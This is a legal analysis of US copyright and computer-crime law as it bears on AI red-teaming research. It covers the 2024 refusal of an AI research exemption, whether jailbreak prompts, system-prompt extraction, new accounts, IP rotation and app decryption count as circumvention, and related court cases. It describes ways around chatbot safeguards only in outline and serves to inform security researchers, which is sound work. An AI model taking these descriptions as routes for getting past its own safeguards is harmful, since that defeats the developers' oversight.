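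She then went through the examples in the record. MasterKey, a jailbreaking study, left the Chinese company Baidu's chatbot out of its main experiment, partly because repeated attempts got the researchers' accounts suspended. That was evidence of obstruction, but the researchers never said that fear of Section 1201 had kept them from getting around the suspensions. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen for showing that its image generator reproduced copyrighted material. He opened two more accounts and lost both, along with the subscription fees, but still finished the project. Midjourney added a warning about "legal action" to its terms, but there was no evidence that it had threatened anyone with a Section 1201 claim.

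The Register's argument is convincing for researchers who mainly worry about losing access, since an exemption would not have made Baidu restore an account. It is weaker for people like Southen, who kept going after several bans, so a lawsuit was the more serious remaining threat. NTIA made a related point, arguing that breaking a user agreement may carry a lower penalty than violating Section 1201. The difference could be very large. Statutory damages start at $200 for each act of circumvention, so if a judge counted a thousand prompts as separate acts, the minimum would be $200,000.

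The exemption's supporters had the burden of proof, and they did not identify anyone who had given up a project because of Section 1201. The Register said that they did not need to provide threatening letters, but she found the lack of any concrete example significant because she doubted that a lawsuit under Section 1201 could succeed. Such evidence is hard to find because researchers seldom publish papers about studies they decided not to do. A few signed statements from researchers who had dropped a particular project would have helped.

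### Jailbreak prompts, new accounts and rate limits

The most useful part of the recommendation for researchers is the Register's explanation of why such a lawsuit would probably fail. A barrier counts as an access control under Section 1201 only if, in its ordinary operation, it requires a person to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to a work. For the lawsuit to succeed, the researcher must also have circumvented that control, for example by decrypting, bypassing or disabling it. The Register applied both tests to each barrier.

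She divided the safeguards on AI models into three kinds: separate filters that check the user's prompt or the model's answer, hidden instructions (known as a system prompt) that the developer adds to the conversation, and training that makes the model less likely to produce harmful text. None of them requires anything like a key, and she noted that an almost unlimited variety of prompts gets through. One study in the record found that OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even when nobody was trying to get around them.

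The Register doubted that a jailbreak prompt circumvents the safeguards, even if they did count as access controls. The system appears to process it like any other prompt, and nothing has been switched off or broken. She thought the closest thing to conventional circumvention was adding a string of seemingly random characters that defeats the model's training, but that even this might not bypass the training any more than clever wording does. She was also skeptical about claims over fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's own data, because harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safety training.

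The Register, however, called login systems a standard example of an access control, so a researcher who hacked one could violate Section 1201. But someone who opens a new account logs in with a valid password, and most district courts that have considered the question have held that using valid credentials without permission is not circumvention. In *I.M.S. Inquiry Management Systems v. Berkshire Information Systems* (2004), a New York court reasoned that a defendant who entered a working password had not bypassed the password system. The Register added in a footnote that placing this conduct outside Section 1201 did not mean she approved of it.

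She did not think that rate limits control access in the required sense either, because users comply by holding back, not by supplying something. Software that waits longer after each error message complies with the limit, and OpenAI's documentation shows customers how to write it. She was more cautious about rotating internet addresses, on which she said she had a "thin record". For support she cited *Couponcabin v. Savings.com* (2016), in which an Indiana court rejected a claim over a system that blocked traffic from certain internet and cloud providers. The defendants could still reach the website through other providers, so the system did not effectively control access.

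Her written conclusions are heavily qualified. She says that the conduct "does not appear" to be circumvention and that a claim is "unlikely", and she bases her findings on the evidence in this record. Her general counsel, Suzy Wilson, was more definite. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Wilson as saying that the proposed research "simply is not within the scope of 1201". It is safer for researchers to rely on the written conclusions, because an opposing lawyer will start by pointing out the qualifications to a judge.

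### NTIA's disagreement over hidden instructions

NTIA supported an exemption for AI trustworthiness research and wanted to drop the requirement that researchers own the device or have the operator's permission. But it agreed with the Register that opening new accounts and evading rate limits are not circumvention. The two disagreed about one use of jailbreak prompts, getting a model to reveal its system prompt. NTIA thought this was circumvention because the developer had trained the model not to disclose the text.

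NTIA's argument is stronger for a system prompt than for a biased answer. The system prompt exists before the researcher asks for it, and the developer may own its copyright. The model generates a biased answer only when prompted, so there is no stored work for the safeguard to block access to. The Register did not discuss this difference and mostly referred back to her general reasoning about jailbreak prompts.

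Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports Wilson's explanation that the agencies split because NTIA tends to look at policy, while the Office looks at what Section 1201 authorizes it to do. The two agencies also read the statute differently. NTIA had to read it as prohibiting some of the research, because otherwise there would have been nothing to exempt. NTIA's reading therefore gives anyone suing researchers a better argument than the Office's does, even though NTIA was friendlier to researchers.

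NTIA proposed a fallback in case the Register would not recommend a new exemption. She could say that the existing exemption for security research covered at least some trustworthiness research, on the theory that a tendency to discriminate is itself a "security flaw or vulnerability". She declined because nobody had asked to expand that exemption in the way the procedure requires, the supporters might not have met the burden of proof, and the conditions on devices and permission would have made the change nearly useless for online services. She never said that bias cannot be a security flaw, so a researcher could still argue that it is, but planning a project around that argument would be unwise.

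### The five acts after the refusal

The Register's view on acts (a) to (c), which all take place on the developer's servers, is reassuring for the university researcher measuring a chatbot's bias.

- Act (a), using jailbreak prompts to obtain biased answers, is the conduct that she discussed in most detail, and she thought it was probably outside Section 1201. The risk would rise if the researcher also tried to extract the system prompt.
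- Act (b), opening a second account after a suspension, is also outside it if the researcher signs up in the normal way. Breaking into the login system would not be.
- Act (c), exceeding the rate limit, depends a little more on the method. Using a second account to send more requests raises no new problem, but the Register was less certain about rotating internet addresses.

The Register's analysis does not help a researcher who commits act (d), breaking the encryption on the downloaded application, because she limited it to online services and the statute lists decrypting an encrypted work as an example of circumvention. The supporters' draft covered AI software on lawfully acquired devices, so it might have protected the researcher if the content filter ran on the phone. The Register removed the part of the request that dealt with the most dangerous act when she narrowed the class. She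 had little choice, because the supporters had concentrated on chatbots and offered no evidence about downloaded software.

For act (e), publishing the method and the code, the refusal helps researchers whose code only sends prompts, but not those whose code decrypts the application.

### What the Register's opinion is worth

An exemption changes the law for three years, but an interpretation given in refusing one is only the Register's view of what the law already means.

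| | Exemption | The Register's 2024 interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Lifts the ban on circumvention for the listed conduct | Says that the ban probably does not apply |
| Conditions on the researcher | Whatever the exemption requires | None |
| Binds judges and private plaintiffs | Yes | No |
| Expiry | After three years unless renewed | None |
| Later Register | Can recommend against renewal for the next period | Can adopt a different interpretation |
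| Earlier tests, if the protection goes | Still covered | Legal only if a court agrees that they were |

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) states that the Librarian adopted the Register's recommendation "in full". The adoption makes the refusal official but does not make the reasoning behind it a rule. The regulation lists exempt conduct, and the tests in Class 4 are not on the list.

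Judges are free to disagree with the Register. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, decided four months before the refusal, the Supreme Court ruled that judges must decide for themselves what an unclear statute means and no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), they may still give an agency's view some weight, depending on how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it is.

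The Register's opinion should do fairly well by that standard. It is detailed, it cites technical studies as well as case law, and her office has worked on Section 1201 since 1998. But she called parts of the record thin, and another agency disagreed with her on system prompts. She also had a separate reason for refusing the petition, so a judge who wanted a different result could say that she never needed to decide what circumvention means.

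The opinion may also be harder to use in a lawsuit over circumvention tools. Section 1201(a)(1)(E) bars using any determination made in the rulemaking as a defense to a claim under any other part of the copyright title, including the ban on distributing such tools. A researcher sued over published code could argue that citing the Register's reasoning is different from relying on an exemption. That seems right, since the same definition of circumvention applies to both the ban on circumvention and the ban on tools, but the plaintiff would certainly cite the provision.

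A later Register could depart from the 2024 view in another rulemaking or a policy study. The Office has changed its reading of Section 1201 before. In 2017 it decided that it could reuse old evidence to renew exemptions. Like the 2024 view, a new interpretation would not bind judges, but researchers would lose their best official authority and companies would gain one.

The interpretation's biggest weakness is that a court could reject it retroactively. If a judge rules in 2028 that a jailbreak prompt is circumvention, the ruling will apply to prompts that a researcher sent in 2025, because it will establish what the statute meant all along.

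Relying on the Register's view would still help a researcher who was taken to court. A prosecutor would struggle to prove a willful violation by someone who followed the published opinion of the responsible federal official, and the researcher could cite the same opinion when asking for reduced damages for an innocent mistake. The researcher in the running case would probably avoid the worst outcomes, but not the cost of defending the lawsuit.

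In some ways, the interpretation is better than the exemption supporters wanted. It does not require good faith or a safe testing environment, and nobody has to renew it. The Register also worried that an exemption could harm researchers by implying that everyone outside its terms was breaking the law. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* calls her reasoning "actually good news" and notes that the Hacking Policy Council had asked for the clarification. Supporters have an interest in describing a defeat that way, but they are largely right about acts (a) to (c), as long as judges agree with the Register.

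### How the interpretation has held up in court

No court appears to have decided whether a prompt by itself can be circumvention. OpenEvidence's lawsuit against Pathway Medical came closest. OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway had used both stolen credentials and "malicious inputs", and Pathway Medical (2025) argued in its defense brief that these allegations did not amount to a circumvention claim.

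The case would have been a good test of the Register's opinion. Under that opinion, both halves of the claim look weak. The prompts would not be circumvention. Using the credentials would not be either, even if Pathway had stolen them, because most district courts ask whether a password works, not how the defendant got it. But OpenEvidence dropped the suit after the telehealth company Doximity bought Pathway, leaving the question open.

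Bloomberg Law reported that OpenEvidence still planned to pursue the allegations in a separate suit against Doximity, which it had filed that June. *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection to Steal AI* describes the central accusation, that Doximity's engineers posed as doctors to manipulate OpenEvidence's model. Doximity asked the judge to dismiss the case in September 2025, according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*, and two months later OpenEvidence's rivals accused it of using the courts for "deceit, harassment and defamation". The dispute could still produce a ruling on the prompts, but companies fighting over trade secrets have little reason to care how it would affect researchers.

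Courts have gone further in cases about automated access to websites. In December 2025, a court ruled in favor of OpenAI over instructions telling bots to stay off a publisher's pages. Sookman (2025), in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*, calls it the first decision of its kind in AI copyright litigation. Circumvention was one of nine claims brought by the publisher, Ziff Davis (S.D.N.Y., *Opinion and Order*, 2025). The decision supports the Register's view that telling people to refrain from something does not control access. It is less helpful on rate limits, because a server enforces those by rejecting the extra requests.

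The July 2026 decision in Reddit's case against SerpApi and Perplexity is more worrying. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains that Google's barrier, SearchGuard, gives the visitor's browser small tasks and gives the visitor CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles meant to tell people from machines. SerpApi allegedly got past it by using proxy servers, which hide where a request comes from, and software that imitated human behavior. Sending traffic through proxies is a common way to rotate internet addresses, and the Register had thought that rotating addresses was probably not circumvention.

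Her view of ordinary rate limits can still hold after the Reddit decision. SearchGuard makes visitors complete a task before letting them in, which looks a lot like the "process" that the statute requires, while a rate limit sets no task. But an AI developer could easily add a CAPTCHA to its sign-up page, or show one to anybody who sends too many requests. A researcher who solved it by hand would be using the system as intended, but many researchers need scripts because they send thousands of prompts, and using a script to solve the CAPTCHA would be much closer to what Reddit accuses SerpApi of.

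The Reddit decision also weakens one of the Register's two arguments about jailbreak prompts. She reasoned that safeguards do not control access partly because so many prompts pass through them. The Reddit court rejected a similar argument with its comparison to a door that opens only for residents, and an AI developer could likewise compare a filter to a lock that opens only for harmless prompts. The decision does not affect her second argument, that a jailbreak prompt goes through the system like any other and disables nothing, so her conclusion now depends more on it. However, the Reddit court only allowed the claims to continue, and it was not considering AI safeguards.

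### The 2027 rulemaking

In her refusal, the Register invited researchers to return in the next rulemaking if they could show that Section 1201 was hindering their research. That rulemaking is now under way. None of the 27 exemptions on the U.S. Copyright Office's renewal list is for AI research, so anyone who wanted one had to file a new petition.

The U.S. Copyright Office's overview of the cycle names only one of the ten classes under consideration, Class 8, which concerns software repair, so it doesn't show whether any other class covers AI research. If one does, its supporters have until Monday, December 7, to submit a supporting comment of up to 25 pages. Otherwise, the next chance to petition will probably be in 2029.

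The 2024 refusal shows fairly clearly what a successful petition would need. The petition should identify a particular lock, such as the encryption on a chatbot application, and explain why a researcher must break it to inspect the content filter. It should concern software that researchers have lawfully obtained, since the Register had "significant reservations" about giving people access to other companies' servers, where they could run up large computing bills. It should also include researchers who could do the work but have held back because of Section 1201. The Register has already accepted that trustworthiness research is likely to be fair use, at least for online services, and the 2000 exemption for filtering software is a useful precedent.

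Petitioners would be wise to leave jailbreak prompts out of any new petition. An exemption for prompts would add little while the 2024 interpretation stands, and asking for one would give opponents a chance to cite the Reddit decision and urge the Register to reconsider.

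## Who controls the copyright exemptions

The Librarian and the Register are due to decide the next set of exemptions in October 2027, but nobody knows who will hold those two offices then. President Trump has tried to dismiss both officials, and the House has passed a bill that would remove the Librarian from the process. Companies can also now ask a court to strike down an exemption. Researchers have not yet lost an exemption because of any of this.

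### Challenging an exemption in court

People usually challenge a federal rule by suing under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets judges set aside an agency's decision if it is unlawful or unreasonable. But the APA does not cover Congress, and the Library of Congress is formally part of the legislative branch.

In February 2022, two trade associations for device makers sued over the exemption for repairing medical devices. A district judge dismissed the case, holding that the Library of Congress was part of "the Congress" and therefore immune. On June 7, 2024, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reversed by two votes to one. The majority opinion, by Rao (2024), allowed the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) to proceed. The Copyright Act already makes the Register's actions subject to the APA, and the majority thought exemptions should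 be open to challenge like other copyright rules. According to Reid's *The Future of Copyright Rulemaking*, the government did not appeal.

Judge Beryl Howell then ruled against the device makers in July 2025 and upheld the exemption (Bloomberg Law, *Anti-Hacking Exemption for Medical Device Repair Upheld Again*, 2025). The D.C. Circuit agreed on September 1, 2026, in an opinion by Judge Michelle Childs, who had dissented in 2024.

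The opinion in *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress* (2026), reproduced by LAW.co, shows how hard it is to win such a case. The judges asked whether the Librarian had considered the right factors and reached a reasonable conclusion on the evidence submitted during the rulemaking, rather than deciding for themselves whether repair is fair use. The device makers argued that the software used for repairs was a separate product with its own market, but they had given the Copyright Office no evidence of this. One of them had told the Office that there was "no independent market" for the software apart from the devices.

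AdvaMed, one of the two associations that had sued, filled that gap in the current rulemaking, and the repair exemption lost its streamlined renewal eight weeks after the court upheld it. An opponent of the security research exemption would probably do better to take evidence to the Copyright Office, as AdvaMed did, than to sue, since judges will defer to the Office's view of that evidence.

Lawsuits also take a long time. The device makers sued over an exemption adopted in 2021, and by the time the D.C. Circuit upheld it, that version had expired and the Librarian had adopted another. The exemption stayed in force throughout, so the delay helped the people who repair devices. A similar delay would hurt researchers if the Librarian refused to renew an exemption and they had to sue to get it back.

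The 2024 ruling creates one new risk. A court that finds an exemption unlawful can end it before its three years are up, which the Librarian cannot do. Researchers who relied on the exemption might then have trouble defending their earlier work, because a plaintiff could argue that the rule was never valid. That argument seems unfair to people who followed a published regulation, and a judge might well reject it, but the problem does not arise when an exemption expires.

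Researchers can use the APA too. Supporters of the AI exemption that the Librarian refused in 2024 could have asked a court to review the refusal, but they would probably have lost, because the judges would have looked at the same thin record the Librarian had.

### Green v. Department of Justice

Matthew Green, a Johns Hopkins cryptographer, and Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer, sued the Justice Department in 2016, arguing that Section 1201 itself violates the First Amendment. Green wanted to publish a book on security research that included working code, and Huang wanted to sell a device for editing encrypted video. They argued that people have to get past digital locks to study and comment on what is behind them, and that making people ask the Librarian of Congress for an exemption every three years amounted to a licensing system for speech.

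The D.C. Circuit first ruled on the case in 2022, when Green and Huang asked for an order protecting them while it continued. The government conceded that Green's book would not break the law, so he faced no real threat of prosecution. Huang lost because the judges thought Section 1201 targets what code does, which is to open a lock, rather than any ideas it expresses. Such a law has to pass a less demanding constitutional test than one that targets a message.

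In August 2024 the court rejected the broader challenge as well. To get the whole ban struck down, Green and Huang had to show that it was unconstitutional in a substantial share of the situations it covers. They had some sympathetic examples, but the ban also applies to much ordinary piracy. The judges also held that the triennial rulemaking is not a licensing system for speech, because the Librarian grants exceptions to a general rule about conduct and does not approve what anyone wants to say.

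A researcher can still argue that applying Section 1201 to a particular project violates the First Amendment. The university researcher in the running case might make this argument if a developer sued over act (d), breaking the application's encryption. The government's concession about Green's book is encouraging for act (e), publishing the method and code, but it does not bind an AI developer, and it concerned a book rather than a ready-made tool.

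*Green* also means that researchers in Washington cannot expect the Constitution to replace an exemption that lapses.

### The dismissals of the Librarian and the Register

Trump dismissed the Librarian, Carla Hayden, on May 8, 2025, and ordered the dismissal of the Register, Shira Perlmutter, two days later. He named Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general, as acting Librarian. Blanche named another Justice Department official, Paul Perkins, as acting Register, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *The May Massacre*.

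The day before Perlmutter's dismissal, her office released a draft report on AI training. In *Testimony of Shira Perlmutter* (2026), she told a Senate subcommittee that the report concluded that training on copyrighted works is likely to be fair use in some circumstances and not in others. She claims that Trump fired her in retaliation for this advice. Nobody seems to have suggested that the exemptions were a reason for her dismissal.

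Perlmutter sued and kept working. Her argument has three steps:

1. Only the Librarian can remove the Register.
2. The law that lets a president fill vacancies temporarily covers executive agencies, and the Library is not one, as SCOTUSblog explains.
3. Blanche was therefore never the acting Librarian and had no power to remove her.

The Justice Department replies in the Solicitor General's *Application to Stay the Interlocutory Injunction* (2025) that the Register is an executive officer whom the president can remove directly.

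The district judge refused to protect Perlmutter's job during the lawsuit, ruling that losing it was not irreparable harm. On September 10, 2025, a divided D.C. Circuit panel ordered Blanche, Perkins and the White House not to interfere with her work while she appealed. IPWatchdog's *D.C. Circuit Says Perlmutter Can Resume Register Role Pending Lawsuit Against Trump* (2025) reports that the majority thought that her removal was "likely unlawful" and that she did not exercise substantial executive power.

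The government took the dispute to the Supreme Court, which waited until it had decided two other cases about presidential dismissals. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the justices wrote that neither Congress nor the courts may "saddle" a president with people he cannot work with. In *Trump v. Cook*, they temporarily protected a Federal Reserve governor from dismissal. On June 30, 2026, the day after both decisions, they let Perlmutter stay in office for now. Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026) describes a two-sentence order that leaves open whether a president can remove officials at the Library. According to IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Trump's Bid to Oust Perlmutter for Now* (2026), the justices stressed that they were not ruling on the merits.

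Both sides then returned to the D.C. Circuit. On August 31, Perlmutter filed a brief that relied on the *Cook* decision (Robertson, 2026, *US copyright chief urges DC Circuit to halt her attempted firing*). In the autumn, the government answered that *Cook* does not entitle her to stay in office during the case (Law360). The Supreme Court's June order appears to be the latest ruling, so Perlmutter is still the Register, but the order protecting her lasts only until the appeals court rules otherwise.

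Uncertainty over who is the acting Librarian could be a bigger problem for the exemptions. Hayden adopted the current ones in October 2024, when her position was undisputed. If Blanche signs the 2027 rule, an opponent could use Perlmutter's argument that he is not the acting Librarian. If someone else at the Library signs it as acting head, an opponent could argue that Blanche was the one entitled to sign. A Senate-confirmed Librarian could reduce the risk by approving the rule again.

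Perlmutter's lawsuit could also threaten the exemptions if she wins. The more firmly judges place her and the Librarian in the legislative branch, the easier it becomes to argue that they lack the authority to make rules that bind the public. The device makers made a version of this argument in their 2022 lawsuit, but the district judge rejected it and they dropped it after the 2024 appeal. A court that accepted it would endanger all the exemptions, because the same two officials are responsible for all of them.

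### The bill to redesign the office

Congress could settle some of these questions by changing the law. On June 8, 2026, the House passed H.R. 6028, the Legislative Branch Agencies Clarification Act, by voice vote (Bloomberg Government, *House Passes Bill to Move Copyright Office to Executive Branch*, 2026). A House committee had approved it 11–0 in May (Bloomberg Law, *House Panel OKs Bill to Let President Pick Copyright Chief*, 2026).

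The U.S. House's *Legislative Branch Agencies Clarification Act* would separate the Copyright Office from the Library of Congress and change the exemption rulemaking.

| | Current law | H.R. 6028 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the Register | The Librarian | The president, with the Senate's consent |
| Register's term | No fixed term | 10 years, renewable for 5 years at a time |
| Who adopts exemptions | The Librarian, on the Register's recommendation | The Register |
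| Role of NTIA, the Commerce Department agency | The Register must consult it, and report and comment on its views | The Register must consult it |
| Who chooses the Librarian | The president, with the Senate's consent | The leaders of both parties in the House and Senate, by majority vote |

The bill would keep the same factors for judging an exemption, including how the ban affects research. It would also amend the 2014 phone-unlocking law to refer both to exemptions the Librarian has already adopted and to later ones the Register adopts. This suggests the drafters expected existing exemptions to survive the change.

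The main argument for the bill is accountability. The House passed a similar measure in 2017 by 378 votes to 48, but the Senate never did. Supporters of that measure argued that an official with so much influence over copyright should go through public Senate confirmation. H.R. 6028 would also require the Register to have experience in copyright law, and senior members from both parties on four congressional committees would jointly suggest three candidates. The president would have to wait for those suggestions but could then choose someone else.

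The bill might appeal even to people who think Trump's dismissals were illegal, since they can consistently believe that the president has this power only if Congress grants it. Joseph Morelle, the senior Democrat on the committee that approved the bill, supports Perlmutter in court through a brief described in Constitutional Accountability Center's *Perlmutter v. Blanche*.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that represented Green in his lawsuit, opposes the bill. Mullin (2026), in *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul*, objects that it would concentrate power over the exemptions in the Copyright Office, which EFF accuses of repeatedly favoring large entertainment companies. The Association of Research Libraries raised the same concern in *Fast Tracking H.R. 6028 Can Threaten Copyright Deposit Function* (2025), and also objected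 that the bill, as introduced, did not say which branch of government the Office would belong to.

The bill would remove a check, as EFF says, but that check has rarely made a difference because Librarians have nearly always followed the Register's recommendation. The new appointment process matters more, because copyright owners care a great deal about who becomes Register and would lobby the White House and the Senate, where independent researchers have much less influence. The ten-year term would do little to protect a Register from politics if the president could end it early, and Bloomberg Government describes the bill as a step toward letting the president both appoint and fire the Register.

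The bill would remove the Register's duty under Section 1201 to report and respond to NTIA's views. NTIA supported unlocking for new phones in 2012 and an exemption for AI research in 2024, and lost both times. Because the Register had to report NTIA's views, the public could read the disagreement and use NTIA's arguments in the next round. Under the bill, a Register could consult NTIA privately without disclosing its advice. NTIA could still publish its own letter, and a court might expect the Register to answer it.

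On the other hand, the bill would make court review more secure. The 2022 lawsuit ran into difficulty because the Librarian adopts the exemptions, while the Copyright Act refers to the Register when it applies the APA. That problem would disappear if the Register adopted them.

The bill is now up to the Senate. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to start again.

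### Whether any exemption has changed

The lawsuits, the dismissals and the bill have not changed any research exemption. The security research exemption remains in force, and the repair exemption is in difficulty only because of new evidence, which its opponents could have produced under any Register of Copyrights.

Exemptions have become easier to change, though. Suppose the D.C. Circuit rules against Perlmutter in spring 2027 and her replacement recommends ending the security research exemption. The replacement would have to explain the reversal, since nobody opposed the last renewal and the Office has already proposed the next one. A poor explanation would give researchers a good case under the APA. But if the Librarian followed the recommendation, the exemption would still expire that October. Unless a judge stepped in quickly, researchers would have to stop breaking locks until their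 lawsuit ended, and the device makers' case took four and a half years.

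## How courts have narrowed the federal hacking law

Judges have mostly narrowed the CFAA since 2012. Researchers have had to rely on them because the CFAA has no exemption procedure like Section 1201's, which lets researchers petition every three years. Breaking a website's terms of use is now unlikely to be a federal crime by itself. Going back to a service after a ban is still risky, and no court appears to have settled whether a jailbreak prompt exceeds a user's authorization.

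### When breaking a website's terms could be a crime

Under the CFAA, people exceed their authorization when they use permitted access to obtain information that they are "not entitled so to obtain". For years, appeals courts disagreed about whether this covers people who are allowed to open a file but do so for a forbidden reason.

In *United States v. Rodriguez* (2010), the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Georgia and Florida, upheld the conviction of a Social Security employee who looked up acquaintances in the agency's databases for personal reasons. EFF points out that this approach let private companies make their terms of service criminally enforceable, because whether access was a crime depended on the computer owner's policies. The Ninth Circuit rejected the approach in *United States v. Nosal* (2012), where Judge Alex Kozinski warned that it could make criminals of people who shop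 on a work computer or lie on a dating website. Midpage's *Van Buren v. United States* lists the main rulings on both sides.

Prosecutors had already tried to use the CFAA to punish a breach of website terms. In 2008 they charged Lori Drew, who had helped create a fake MySpace profile used to harass a 13-year-old girl. The girl then killed herself. A jury convicted Drew of misdemeanors on the theory that the profile broke MySpace's terms. The judge threw out the verdict in 2009 because reading the law that way would make it too vague. The ruling is relevant to researchers who test websites for discrimination, because they also create fake profiles.

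In 2016, some of those researchers and a news organization, represented by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), sued the Justice Department in the case that became *Sandvig v. Barr*. Two of the researchers, Alan Mislove and Christopher Wilson of Northeastern University, planned to post fake job openings and fake job seekers on hiring websites to test whether the sites' algorithms ranked people differently by race or gender. The sites' terms prohibited false information, and the researchers argued that prosecuting them for breaking those terms would violate the First Amendment.

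Judge John Bates ruled in March 2020 that the plan would not violate the CFAA. He thought the act covered people who get past a real barrier, such as a password check, and he did not want every website writing its own criminal law. He dismissed the case as moot without deciding the constitutional question. The researchers got the answer they needed, but it took almost four years, and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges.

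### Van Buren and the gates

The Supreme Court settled the main disagreement in June 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police officer, searched for a license plate on his department's computer system in exchange for money, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*. He had a valid login, but department policy allowed searches only for police work. The Eleventh Circuit followed *Rodriguez* and upheld his conviction under the CFAA.

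The justices reversed it, six to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion held that a person exceeds authorized access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases. Van Buren was allowed into the database, so his bad motive did not matter. Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA* quotes the test as "a gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a system, or a particular area within it.

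In a footnote, the Court left open whether only technological barriers, such as passwords, count as gates, or whether "limits contained in contracts or policies" also count. If a written rule can be a gate, an employee violates the CFAA by opening an unlocked payroll folder that the company has told employees in writing never to open. A rule that employees may open the folder only for work would still not be a gate, because the Court rejected limits that depend on a person's purpose.

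Most terms of use that worry AI researchers are closer to the second kind of rule. A ban on eliciting hateful output, for example, limits how people use a chatbot they are allowed to access. A clause forbidding suspended users from opening another account is more dangerous for researchers because it bars a particular person from access.

In August 2025 the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, moved toward limiting the CFAA to people who bypass a technical barrier. In *NRA Group v. Durenleau*, an employee at home with COVID-19 had a colleague log in to her work account and send her a spreadsheet of passwords, against company rules. The court held that current employees who break workplace computer policies do not violate the CFAA unless they engage in code-based hacking. The decision is encouraging for researchers, but a judge could limit it to employees.

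Researchers can also use *Van Buren* to dispute a company's claimed losses. The majority wrote that the act's definitions of "damage" and "loss" focus on technological harms, such as corrupted files. X Corp. sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published critical research on hate speech on X, for breach of contract and under the CFAA. A federal judge in California dismissed the suit in March 2024, partly because the cost of X's internal investigation was not a technological harm. X appealed. The trial judge in Amazon's case against Perplexity was much more willing to count employees' time, so a company may still be able to show $5,000 in losses.

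### hiQ won on hacking and lost on contract

The Ninth Circuit applied the new test to public websites in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022). hiQ collected information from public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might quit. LinkedIn sent a cease-and-desist letter in 2017, and hiQ sued for the right to continue. The judges reasoned that a page anyone can view without logging in has no barrier to access, so collecting information from it was probably not access "without authorization". They upheld a preliminary injunction that kept LinkedIn from blocking hiQ.

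hiQ won that ruling, but after the case returned to the trial court, the judge found that the company had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping data and by using fake profiles. hiQ then accepted a judgment with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). A university researcher measuring bias would probably cause much smaller losses, but an injunction alone could end the project.

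### Why a ban changes the risk

Legal risk under the CFAA rises sharply once a company has told someone to stop accessing its service. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the defendant was a startup that let people manage several social networks in one place and accessed their Facebook accounts with their permission. In December 2008, Facebook sent Power Ventures a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its IP address. Power Ventures switched to other addresses and continued.

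The Ninth Circuit held that the users' permission was enough at first, but not after Facebook's letter, because the letter made clear to Power Ventures that Facebook had withdrawn its permission. The court also said that breaking terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA. Power Ventures' chief executive was personally liable, and the damages eventually came to about $80,000.

*Van Buren* arguably weakened *Power Ventures*, since a letter is not a technological gate, but the Ninth Circuit has not overruled the decision. In *hiQ*, it distinguished *Power Ventures* because the Facebook data was behind a login. According to Cooley, a trial judge granted Amazon an injunction against Perplexity in March 2026 because Amazon had not authorized the access, regardless of what its customers had allowed. The Ninth Circuit reversed that August. McCarthy (2026) welcomes the reversal in *Ninth Circuit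 Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* but notes that it was not the outright rejection of *Power Ventures* that some had hoped for. On September 10, the court refused another request from Amazon to block Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

The Amazon ruling treats users as the ones accessing the site. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against those users, a question the judges did not decide.

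The same ruling does offer researchers a safer way to collect data. According to Ropes & Gray, the judges discussed an earlier case, *Meta v. BrandTotal*, in which a browser extension passively collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. A trial judge had decided that the extension did not access Facebook's servers by doing this. Researchers could ask volunteers to install a similar extension that records a chatbot's answers. The researchers would then have a good argument that they had never accessed the developer's computers, although the volunteers might still be breaking the terms of use.

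### Acts (a) to (c) under these rulings

In the running case, a university researcher tests a chatbot for bias without the developer's agreement.

- **Act (a), jailbreak prompts.** The developer's ban on jailbreaking should not support a CFAA claim by itself, because it restricts how people use a service they are allowed to enter. The developer would have to show that the model's safeguards are gates.
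- **Act (b), a second account after a suspension.** This is still the most dangerous act. *Sandvig* helps with false sign-up details, but no website had banned those researchers. The developer would cite *Power Ventures* and say that it had withdrawn its permission. The researcher could answer that an automated notice closed an account without banning a person, and that the developer's own system then let them back in. That answer would be much weaker after a personal letter.
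- **Act (c), exceeding the rate limit.** A message saying "try again in an hour" does not withdraw permission to use the service. In a footnote to *Power Ventures*, the judges added that getting around a blocked internet address is not enough without more, because people may not know about the block or may think that someone else caused it. A researcher who rotates addresses after a clear warning would have a weaker defense.

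A suspended researcher who borrows a colleague's account instead of doing act (b) still risks liability. The court in *Power Ventures* warned that a person who has lost permission cannot avoid liability by enlisting someone else to help. The researcher could use the Amazon ruling to argue that the colleague is the one accessing the service, but California's hacking law also covers someone who causes another person to access a computer.

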